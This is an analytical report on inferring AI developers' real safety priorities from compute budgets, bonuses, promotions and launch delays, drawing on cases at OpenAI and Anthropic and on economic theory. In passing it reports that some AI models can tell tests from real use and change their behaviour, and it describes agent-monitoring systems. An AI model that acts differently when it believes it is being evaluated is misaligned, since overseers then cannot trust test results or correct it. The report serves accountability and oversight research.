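# Inferring AI developers' real safety priorities from rewards, promotions and budgets

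## Why look at rewards and budgets instead of statements?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their leaders say that safety comes first. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 led to a public dispute over whether the companies act on this when safety gets in the way of a product. Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

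*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) lists several reasons outsiders had to expect better of OpenAI. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The company had also pledged 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team. But Leike said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team almost as soon as he left.

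Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that weekend. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they wrote that safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model, and that it would be fine if meeting the company's safety bar delayed releases. OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work across the company. In the full reply, published in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they also wrote that there is "no proven playbook" for the path to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. By the end of the month, OpenAI had also announced a Safety and Security Committee headed by Altman (Fortune, 2024).

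Both sides may have been sincere. A reader cannot tell which of the two posts gives the better picture of the company, because neither contains a figure. A record of how much compute the team requested and how much it received would be much better evidence, and so would a list of the launches that OpenAI had postponed.

Leike's statement is also one insider's account. He knew his own team's situation best, but he had lost an argument about it and soon joined Anthropic, a direct competitor (Fortune, 2024). His co-lead Ilya Sutskever, who left the same week, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build a general AI "that is both safe and beneficial". OpenAI may also have had an innocent reason for ending the team, such as deciding that safety research works better inside the groups that build the models. Salib rejects a blunter explanation, that OpenAI was merely closing an obsolete division,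 because both men could have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable. His argument doesn't rule out that Leike and Altman disagreed in good faith about how to organise the same work.

Staff at other developers have made similar complaints. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that unnamed employees of the two companies feared executives would choose profit over safety. A spokesperson for OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the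 company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". As in 2024, employees raised concerns and the companies responded with assurances.

### What safety staff do

Safety work is the research, testing and monitoring that aims to stop models from causing serious harm. Developers divide it in different ways, but most of it falls into four categories.

Alignment research tries to make models reliably act as people intend. Anthropic describes its Alignment team as working to keep future models "helpful, honest, and harmless". Its separate Interpretability team studies how models work internally. Much of this research is long-term and not tied to a product, so it is easy to postpone.

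Dangerous-capability testing comes closer to launch. Staff test whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, or could cause trouble while acting on its own. According to a speaker in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, staff there write a capabilities report after each new round of tests, and a safeguards report where the results call for protections. Other internal teams comment on both reports, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The testers only advise, so how much influence they have depends on the people above them.

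Misuse safeguards are the filters, account rules and other defences that keep customers from getting harmful help from a model. Safeguards researchers spend much of their time on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. When Anthropic announced a safeguards research team, it also gave the team the job of developing ways to monitor for misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the models themselves.

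Monitoring has grown as developers hand more of their own work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's figures for August 2026. One system checks agents' actions before they happen, and it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Monitoring on this scale is a running cost.

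### What they compete for

All of this uses resources that are also wanted by product teams and by capability teams, which do the research and engineering that makes models more able. Compute, or computing power, is the easiest of these resources to count. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, divide a developer's compute into serving customers, classifiers that check for misuse, research that advances capabilities, research that does not, and idle chips. When no chips are idle, chip time given to one use is unavailable for the others.

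A safety budget is more informative to an outsider who also knows what the company cut to fund it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) illustrates why with a model of a developer that splits a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the compute for extra safety research comes from customers, they lose some service and new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capability research, the capabilities arrive later, and safety knowledge has more time to build up before each one. The model is a simplification, in which a regulator sets the limits that a company's executives would set in practice.

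Protection can be expensive even where no research is involved. In August 2026 OpenAI put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% in compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. (The match with the earlier 20% pledge is a coincidence; the pledge concerned research by a single team.)

Senior people are also scarce, and the same people can often do either safety or product work. Leike, for example, co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its behaviour. Salib notes that the method is credited with making chatbots useful. A developer that wants such people to work on safety has to match the pay and standing they would get for building products. Pay also affects how other staff use their time. An engineer whose bonus depends on shipping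 a feature by June has a reason to resent a safety review that could delay it.

The last scarce resource is time before launch. Testing takes weeks, fixing the problems it finds takes longer, and competitors release models in the meantime. A developer gives up much more by testing for a few extra days when a rival is about to launch than when its own product is already late for other reasons.

### The evidence and who wants it

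A public statement about safety is easy to make and can serve other purposes. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the question of what the companies stand to gain from warning the world about their own systems. Choices between competing goals are harder to fake, because favouring one goal leaves less for another. An organisation's revealed priority is what such choices show about its values, and this report uses four kinds of evidence to infer it.

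| Evidence | What to look at | An innocent reason for a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The part of a named total that goes to safety work, and whether teams get what leaders promised them | Some safety research needs few chips |
| Pay | What bonuses, targets and share awards reward in practice | Rival employers bid up the price of some skills |
| Promotion and standing | Who rises, who leaves, and whose objections managers have to answer | Small teams have few senior posts to offer |
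| Tolerated delay | Launches or training runs that the company held back over a safety concern, and what that cost | The model passed its tests on time |

The right-hand column is there because each of these facts can mislead. According to IT之家, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly measure the effort put into it. A developer could give safety a small share and still fund every experiment its safety researchers propose, or give it a large share and ignore the findings.

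Two kinds of reader, in very different positions, want this evidence. The first is outsiders, such as regulators, investors, journalists, and researchers deciding whether to take a job, who see only fragments. Anthropic's leaders concede this. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) begins by admitting that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs, and offers the division of compute as one of three public measures. The compute figures cover a single week in July. Anthropic chose the week and defined the categories, but it also announced plans for outside evaluators to work inside the company and check such numbers.

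Other disclosures depend on what the rest of the industry is doing. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, because his counterpart at OpenAI had just published the same thing. "Labs rarely share this kind of data," Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Those figures concern the growth of capabilities, which companies have commercial reasons to advertise. They don't have the same reason to publish a bonus formula or a list of refused compute requests. Google's and Meta's AI labs are even harder to assess from outside, since each is part of a much larger company whose accounts cover many other businesses.

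The other reader is the board of directors. A board can demand the pay plans, compute logs and minutes of launch meetings, and question the people who wrote them. Often it does not, because directors are part-time, they rely on executives to decide what reaches them, and asking for raw records can look like an accusation. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but no routine supply of facts that did not pass through him. When it tried to remove him in November 2023, the directors said, by Salib's account, that they did not trust him to share safety-relevant information candidly. Altman came back and the safety-minded directors lost their seats.

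Dean and Larsen expect that a duty to publish would help with this. They argue that if a false disclosure carried real liability, the chief executive and the board would check the figures carefully for their own sake. They grant that executives could still deceive, and that employees below them could mislead the leadership.

### Banks and drug companies

An AI developer that rewards its teams for launching on schedule creates much the same problem that two older industries, lending and pharmaceuticals, have had to deal with. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each loan collects it this year, but the borrower may default three years from now. A drug company's sales representative who is paid by the number of prescriptions has a reason to play down side effects, which patients may take years to develop. In both cases, employees are rewarded quickly for volume, while the harm comes later and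 falls largely on other people.

The industries also all employ people whose job involves slowing colleagues down. Banks have risk managers, drug companies have compliance officers, and AI developers have safety evaluators. These staff, known as control functions, cost money and bring in no sales, and their success is hard to see because it means problems don't occur. This makes them vulnerable to cuts and pressure when budgets are tight or a deadline is near. Bank supervisors and the authorities that police drug marketing have responded by examining pay, targets and reporting lines without waiting for losses to appear. Their experience is the closest thing available to a test of this method.

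A bank can count its bad loans, and a drug company can count reports of side effects or sales visits that broke the rules, but there is no agreed way to measure what AI safety staff produce. The catastrophes that worry them most have not happened, so there is no record of losses. Test results are an unreliable substitute because some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* summarises this finding from the International AI Safety Report.

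Even the boundary between safety and capability work is disputed. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider it too fuzzy for exact classification, and would rather count some harmless work as capability work than miss work that advances capabilities. Dean and Larsen similarly count any compute that advances capabilities at all as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. Leike's best-known invention would count as capability work under that rule. The rule suits their purpose, which is to slow AI progress without leaving loopholes, but it would understate the safety effort of a developer whose research serves both ends. A looser rule would let a company relabel product work as safety work.

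The difficulty also affects pay. A bank can hold back part of a lender's bonus and cancel it if the loans go bad. An AI developer that wanted to do the same for its launch managers or safety researchers would first have to define which outcomes count as failures in their work.

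## When does a reward or a budget count as evidence of priorities?

In the 1930s economists explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction buyers get from goods, but nobody knew how to measure it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on observed choices instead. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), he wanted to derive the same predictions from choices alone. His main condition was that choices be consistent. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, she should not buy the second when she could afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to longer chains of choices. A shopper who meets this extended condition behaves as if she were maximising some utility function, so an observer can work out her ranking of goods from her receipts.

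Beck argues that purchase records alone don't reveal what people prefer, because choices also depend on beliefs. He gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will wrongly predict her next meal. Models of consumer choice usually assume that shoppers know what they are buying, which avoids the problem.

Leaders of AI developers disagree about how dangerous their products are, so a small safety budget reflects an opinion about risk as well as values. Executives who think that current models cannot cause a catastrophe will spend little on preventing one, even if they care about catastrophes as much as their rivals do. An auditor needs the company's internal risk assessments to separate its leaders' opinions about risk from their values. Leaders' statements also have some use as evidence of what they believe.

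### Companies are harder to read than shoppers

Many people make a company's decisions, and their joint choices can be inconsistent even when each person's choices are consistent. Suppose three directors can launch a model now, launch a limited version or delay. The first prefers them in that order. The second ranks the limited version first, then delay, then launch, and the third ranks delay first, then launch, then the limited version. The board would vote two to one for launching over the limited version, for the limited version over delay, and for delay over launching. The outcome depends on which pair the chair puts to the vote first, so an outsider who sees only the result learns little about the company's priorities.

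Outsiders can see the goods and prices available to Samuelson's shopper, but they rarely see the research proposals and launch dates that a developer rejected. A developer's constraints also change. If it gives safety 20% of 10,000 chips one year and 10% of 40,000 the next, safety gets twice as many chips even though its share has halved. A reader who knew only the percentages would conclude that the developer had cut back on safety.

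### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Even when the facts are clear, a reward may not reflect what the people who set it want. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 paper by the management scholar Steven Kerr, gives the example of an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones kept quiet, so new clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

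The company's annual raises made this worse. Outstanding clerks got 5%, nearly everyone else got 4%, and even grossly negligent clerks got 3%. But a clerk who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise, so the company got good attendance rather than the good performance it hoped for.

Two of the common follies Kerr lists would matter at an AI developer. Managers hope for quality but reward staff for shipping on schedule, even with defects. They also hope to hear bad news early but reward people who report good news.

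He suggests four causes. Managers like simple numbers, overlook work that is hard to see, and sometimes put fairness ahead of results. The fourth is hypocrisy, where the people in charge may be getting what they want despite saying otherwise. His example is American judges who promise to be tough on crime in campaigns funded by defence lawyers.

A launch bonus that ignores safety could have any of these causes, and the written plan would look the same in each case. The company's response to criticism is more informative. Kerr expects most managers to be surprised to learn what their firms actually reward. Managers who made an honest mistake have a reason to correct it, so a second incentive audit a year or two later could reveal more about their priorities.

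Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend mixed rewards because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A developer might pay for speed because it relies on formal rules and professional norms to protect safety. Whether that works depends on how strong the rules are when a launch is at stake. Bonuses are also only part of how a company rewards people. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises research on management control for reducing reward systems to incentive pay and neglecting other influences on behaviour.

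### Why a missing safety bonus proves little

A company that cares about safety may have a good reason to pay no safety bonus. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides attention among several tasks, some of them hard to measure. In one example, a teacher whose bonus depends on test scores neglects students' curiosity and creative thinking.

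The same reasoning applies to an engineer who ships features (task 1) and makes the product safe (task 2). The employer cannot see her effort on each task, e₁ and e₂. It sees only two scores, x₁ and x₂, each equal to the effort plus some random error. Her pay is

w = a + b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂

where a is a fixed salary and b₁ and b₂ are bonus rates. Suppose that her tiredness depends only on her total hours, and that she would happily work 40 hours a week without any bonus.

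An extra hour on features adds b₁ to her expected pay, and an extra hour on safety adds b₂. The two hours are equally tiring. If b₁ is larger than b₂, even slightly, she does best by spending all her time on features. She will do both tasks only if the two rates are equal.

The employer could fix this by raising b₂, but its safety score x₂ is mostly error, so a large b₂ would make the engineer's pay depend heavily on chance. To accept that risk, she would want extra pay of ½·r·b₂²·σ₂², where r is her dislike of risk and σ₂² is the variance of the error in the safety score. The bonus therefore costs the employer more when safety is measured less accurately. If the employer cannot measure safety at all, b₂ has to be zero, and b₁ must then be zero as well. On a flat salary the engineer doesn't mind how she divides her 40 hours, so she follows the employer's instructions.

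Suppose a product's value equals the hours spent on features multiplied by the hours spent on safety, so it is worthless if nobody works on safety. An engineer on a flat salary who spends 20 hours on each task produces a value of 400. A bonus for features might persuade the engineer to work 45 hours, all on features, which would produce a value of zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that a flat salary is better than such a bonus when the employer can't measure a vital task, even if the employee doesn't mind risk.

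In a milder case, extra work on features displaces only some of the safety work. If the employer still cannot measure safety, the best bonus rate for features is

b₁ = (B₁ − k·B₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·m)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of a little more feature effort and a little more safety effort, and k is the safety effort lost for each extra unit of feature effort. σ₁² is the variance of the error in the feature score, and m measures how quickly extra feature work becomes a burden to the engineer. If B₁ is 100, B₂ is 80 and k is 0.5, the lost safety effort lowers the numerator from 100 to 60. If k·B₂ is larger than B₁, the company should pay no feature bonus.

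An outsider who finds no safety bonuses at a developer cannot conclude that its leaders are indifferent to safety. Bonuses for work that competes with safety are more revealing. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing rewards for the alternatives. They also find that the employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks in another. A developer could therefore care about safety and still pay its sales staff on commission and its safety evaluators a flat salary. It would be much more worrying if a manager with a large launch bonus also decided whether the test results justified the launch.

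Some evidence from ordinary businesses fits the theory. In the fast-food chains Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives. In the electronic components industry, the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force was difficulty in measuring each salesperson's results.

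For AI developers, the weak point is the assumption that a salaried employee doesn't mind which task she does. If capability work brings promotion or prestige, or is more fun, she has a reason to favour it that doesn't appear in any bonus plan. Share awards may also give her a reason to favour it, since a successful product is likely to raise a company's value sooner than preventing an accident would.

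### Signals that are expensive to copy

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why some actions reveal hidden qualities. Employers cannot see how able a job applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree. Employers can therefore infer ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

For an AI developer, the hidden quality is how much its leaders care about safety. Let V be what the company gains if outsiders believe that it puts safety first, for example through easier hiring or lighter regulation. An action separates sincere companies from imitators if it costs the sincere ones less than V and the imitators more than V. Since a million dollars of spending costs both the same, the difference has to come from what they get in return. For example, a sincere developer values finding out through six weeks of extra testing whether its model is dangerous,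 while an imitator gains only a better reputation.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this thinking to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The brief distinguishes four mechanisms:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be embarrassing to break.
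- Sunk costs are part of the price from the start, as with large investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as with continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is one example.

OpenAI tried to bind itself by pledging 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team. The penalty for falling short was criticism, which a company may decide it can tolerate.

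*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines two weaknesses of such signals. The paper is about how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, but both points also apply to companies. First, a large enough prize makes patient deception worthwhile. An aggressive state could act with restraint until it had the decisive technology and then break its word. Similarly, a company that expected enormous profits from leading the industry could fund a generous safety team for years only to gain trust. Second, the people in charge change, and so do their aims, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A costly decision under one chief executive is weaker evidence about the company under the next.

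### How far should one sign move an outsider's opinion?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. The percentages that follow are invented. An outsider starts with a 50% belief that a developer puts safety first. She thinks that 60% of safety-first developers have a large safety budget, and that 40% of the others do too. When she sees a large budget, her new belief is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

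Now suppose she sees a developer accept a six-week delay for safety reasons while a rival ships its product. She would expect this at 50% of safety-first developers and only 10% of the others, so the same calculation raises her probability that the developer is safety-first from 50% to 83%. The delay is less common than the large budget among safety-first developers, but it is much better evidence because so few of the others would accept it. Safety-first developers are 5 times as likely as the others to accept the delay, but only 1.5 times as likely to have the large budget.

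If the two signs are independent within each group of developers, she can multiply the ratios, and her belief that the developer puts safety first rises to 88%. But some developers may fund a big team and postpone a launch for the same reason, to gain a reputation for safety before a new law passes. Suppose that among developers with large budgets, 50% of the safety-first ones still delay, but so do 20% of the others. Her belief after seeing both signs is then 79%, which is lower than after seeing the delay alone because the budget makes the reputational explanation more likely.

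The dependence can also work the other way. If the others can rarely manage both a large budget and a delay, so that only 2% of those with large budgets would delay, the two signs together bring her estimate to 97%.

| What the outsider sees | Belief if she starts at 50% | Belief if she starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Large safety budget | 60% | 27% |
| Six-week delay while a rival ships | 83% | 56% |
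| Both, independent | 88% | 65% |
| Both, with a shared reputational motive | 79% | 48% |
| No such delay | 36% | 12% |

The absence of a delay is also evidence, as the last row shows. It counts against the developer, but it changes an undecided outsider's view much less than a delay would, because half of the safety-first developers never have a delay either.

Nobody can look up the percentages for real developers, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and no agreed list of which ones put safety first. The calculation is still useful because critics and defenders who use it have to estimate how often a company with the opposite priorities would have done the same thing.

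### Does competition leave developers any choice?

Some critics think it is a mistake to infer developers' priorities from rewards and budgets, because competition forces every frontier developer to maximise profit. Training the best models costs billions of dollars. Investors and cloud companies supply the money in the hope of a return, and they can take it elsewhere. A developer that gave up much profit for safety would lose its chips and staff and soon stop being a frontier developer. On this view, a safety budget shows only how much safety the company's customers, recruits and regulators currently demand.

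The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman seems to support this. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and the staff who wanted to follow him, and the board reversed its decision within days.

If its chief executive's account is accurate, Anthropic is a counterexample to the strict form of the argument, which implies that a developer that accepts a real commercial loss for safety will fall behind. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by holding back its first model. The company still stayed at the frontier. However, Amodei has an interest in telling the story this way, and Anthropic was then small and had much less revenue at risk.

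A later decision by the same company points in the other direction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets the conditions for releasing its frontier models. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version no longer commits the company to withholding potentially unsafe models when another developer has already released such models.

The two cases suggest that competition narrows a developer's choices without removing them. A decision is evidence of values only if the company could have survived the alternative. Much safety work fails this test, because filters that prevent embarrassing failures help sell the product, so a company that cared only about profit would pay for them too. Spending on research into controlling models that do not exist yet is more informative because its commercial payoff is less obvious.

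Knowing the motive also helps predict what a company will do next. A safety budget that exists only because large customers ask for it is likely to shrink when they stop asking.

### Stated values and practised values

*The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015), a large study of American companies, offers some evidence on how much stated values matter and on the effect of market pressure. It compares the values that companies advertise with the ones that employees see in practice. In 2011, the researchers collected the values listed on the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Of these sites, 85% had a section on corporate culture, 80% listed innovation and 70% listed integrity.

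Advertising these values had no detectable relation to profitability, stock-market valuation or the frequency of class-action lawsuits. The one exception was customer satisfaction, which was higher at companies that advertised integrity. Guiso and colleagues suggest that many of the claims are cheap talk, since it costs almost nothing to put a value on a website. In an earlier draft, they also reported that advertised values were uncorrelated with the values that employees, and even managers, shared.

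Guiso and colleagues measured the values companies practised using surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. The sample covered 679 companies and about 410,000 full-time employees between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words" on a scale from 1 to 5. Contented employees may give high marks to everything, so the researchers controlled for answers to statements that should have little to do with integrity, such as whether the workplace was physically safe.

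With that control, a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived integrity was associated with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. When the control was instead whether employees felt they could be themselves at work, the figure was 0.47, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of control. The study cannot prove that integrity caused the better results. The companies were also not typical, because they had applied to appear on a list of good employers.

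Employees' anonymous answers can contain information that a company's statements lack. A board that wants to know whether safety really comes first could ask staff whether managers' actions match what they say about safety, and compare the answers across teams and years.

The study is also relevant to the argument about competition. Perceived integrity was 0.21 standard deviations lower at publicly traded companies than at similar private ones, and lower still where a shareholder owned at least 5% of the stock. Both findings fit the idea that pressure from investors weakens a company's other values. But the difference is modest, and companies that choose to go public may differ in other ways. Only two companies in the sample had data from before and after they went public, and perceived integrity fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other.

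### What happens when people watch the measure

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. The idea, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any measure with consequences for the people it covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. Her pupils' scores were then weak evidence of what they knew.

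The same could happen to every sign of safety priorities that outsiders learn to look for. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists open problems with such signals, including how easily a company can fake one and how perverse incentives change its meaning. If regulators and recruits began to reward developers for devoting a high share of compute to safety, developers would have a reason to classify borderline projects as safety work. In the invented example, the proportion of other developers with a large safety budget might rise from 40% to 55%, and seeing a large budget would then raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to only 52%.

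Delays are harder to fake because a rival gains customers in the meantime. But a company whose model is late for technical reasons can announce that it is taking extra time for safety. An auditor can check this claim against records that staff made for other purposes before anyone thought of them as evidence, such as logs of which teams were assigned chips or the engineering schedule from the month before the announcement.

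## How much compute and research effort goes to safety?

Records of which teams received chips rarely become public. The best-known exception involves OpenAI's Superalignment team. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Ten months later OpenAI had disbanded the team, and Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

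The pledge covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by that July, not compute it acquired later. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the amount. The pledge might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its capacity then doubled every year.

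| Year | Total compute | Team's share if it gets 20 units a year | Team's share if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Even on the more generous reading, the team would end up with 2.5% of the company's compute, and OpenAI would have kept its word.

In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's actual share at 1–2%. That is far below 20%, but it is compatible with reading the pledge as allowing most of the compute to arrive in the fourth year. OpenAI ended the team in the first year, so outsiders never saw whether the compute would have arrived later. The pledge was loose enough that OpenAI's leaders could have defended almost any early allocation, so it put little pressure on the company.

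The refused requests that Kahn describes are harder to defend. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and between budgets researchers could request extra chips for new projects, which the company called "flex" compute. About half a dozen sources told Kahn that senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's flex requests, even though its budget was far below the promised level. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, communicated the refusals, and the sources said that others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

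These refusals are better evidence than the missing 20%, because they don't depend on how one reads the pledge. The team wanted to run experiments, and managers preferred to use the chips for something else. According to one source, the shortage blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. But chips were scarce, and OpenAI may have refused product and capability teams just as often. Kahn doesn't report how often other teams were refused, so it is hard to say whether managers treated safety worse than other work.

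The sources, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their shares, also disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sources described Sutskever as the only team member with enough political capital to get it chips. If they were right, the team's compute depended more on Sutskever's standing with other executives than on a public promise.

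In August 2024 Altman described the pledge more broadly, writing on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. The original pledge had covered only the Superalignment team's research. Under Altman's version, tests of current models and filters against misuse could also count. His version also seems to refer to all of OpenAI's compute, not only what it had secured by July 2023, which would make it more demanding. He did not say how much compute the company had used for safety so far.

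### Anthropic's 6%

The best current figure comes from Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated in September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development (R&D) compute between 13 and 20 July.

Anthropic published the estimate days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". If developers agreed to slow down, records of how they divided their compute would help others check that they had. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift under such a slowdown. It published the estimate mainly to show how fast capability work is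 moving, and the figure for safety's share is partly a by-product.

Anthropic used a narrow definition of safety research. IT之家 reports that the company excluded work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the compute for misuse classifiers. Both exclusions lower the figure, which is why Anthropic calls it conservative. A company trying to look good could have chosen a looser definition, but readers cannot check how Anthropic sorted its projects.

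News outlets disagree about what a second figure in the same disclosure, about 12%, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the R&D that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes reports it as the share of all R&D compute that went to such AI-driven work, in which case it doesn't measure safety's share at all. The 6% figure for safety is safer to use because both outlets agree on it.

A single week may also be unusual. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of compute for R&D, with 30 going to one large training run and 3.6, or 6%, to safety research. When the training run ends, the company uses those 30 units to serve customers for a while. Safety research still has 3.6 units, but its share of R&D compute has doubled to 12%. A measurement can also understate safety's usual share if safety staff run most of their tests in the weeks before a launch and the measurement falls in a quiet month. Measuring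 several weeks, picked at random by someone outside the company, would show whether 6% is typical. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed could pick the weeks.

It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has published anything comparable. OpenAI's 20% pledge doesn't show how much it actually used, and the 20% overhead it reported for its new monitoring in August 2026 is for one safeguard and isn't a share of research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the total computing power that each of the five developers (with xAI listed as SpaceXAI) uses for R&D and for inference, which means running finished models. The estimates include rented chips, because some developers rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Multiplying such a total by the share used for safety would give the absolute amount of safety compute,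 but there is no reliable share for four of the five developers.

Ranking companies would be premature, even with five published shares. IT之家 notes that Anthropic calls its measures prototypes and says comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent checks.

### A share of what?

The developer in the last example had 60 units of R&D compute. Suppose it has 100 units in total, and that outside R&D it uses 4 units for misuse classifiers and 4 for monitoring its own AI agents. All of the following figures are then arithmetically correct.

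| What counts as safety | Units | Total used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 3.6 | R&D compute (60) | 6% |
| Safety research | 3.6 | All compute (100) | 3.6% |
| Safety research, classifiers and monitoring | 11.6 | All compute (100) | 11.6% |
| Safety research, classifiers and monitoring | 11.6 | R&D compute (60) | 19.3% |

The last row is misleading because it counts safeguards that run outside R&D in the numerator but excludes them from the total. A developer could still claim in a press release that safety compute "equals 19% of our research compute", and few readers would notice the problem. The developer's allocation of chips is the same in the top and bottom rows.

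The first three rows are useful for different questions. The 6% is more useful for judging how hard a company is working on the control of future models. The 11.6% is a better guide to the total burden that safety places on the business, though it includes safeguards that may pay for themselves.

The choice of total also affects comparisons between companies. A developer with few customers uses most of its compute for R&D, so safety's share of R&D compute will be close to its share of all compute. At a developer with hundreds of millions of users, safety's share of all compute may look tiny even if safety research is well funded. Google and Meta are harder still to compare, because their chips also serve search, advertising and other products that have little to do with frontier models. Including or excluding those chips can change safety's share more than any decision about safety.

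### Work that serves both ends

The numerator is just as debatable. Suppose that, of the 56.4 units our developer spends on other R&D, 6 go to training methods that make its model better at following instructions. This pleases customers and also makes the model less likely to do something its users never asked for. Counting those 6 units as safety research would raise safety's share of R&D compute from 6% to 16%, but Anthropic's rule would exclude them.

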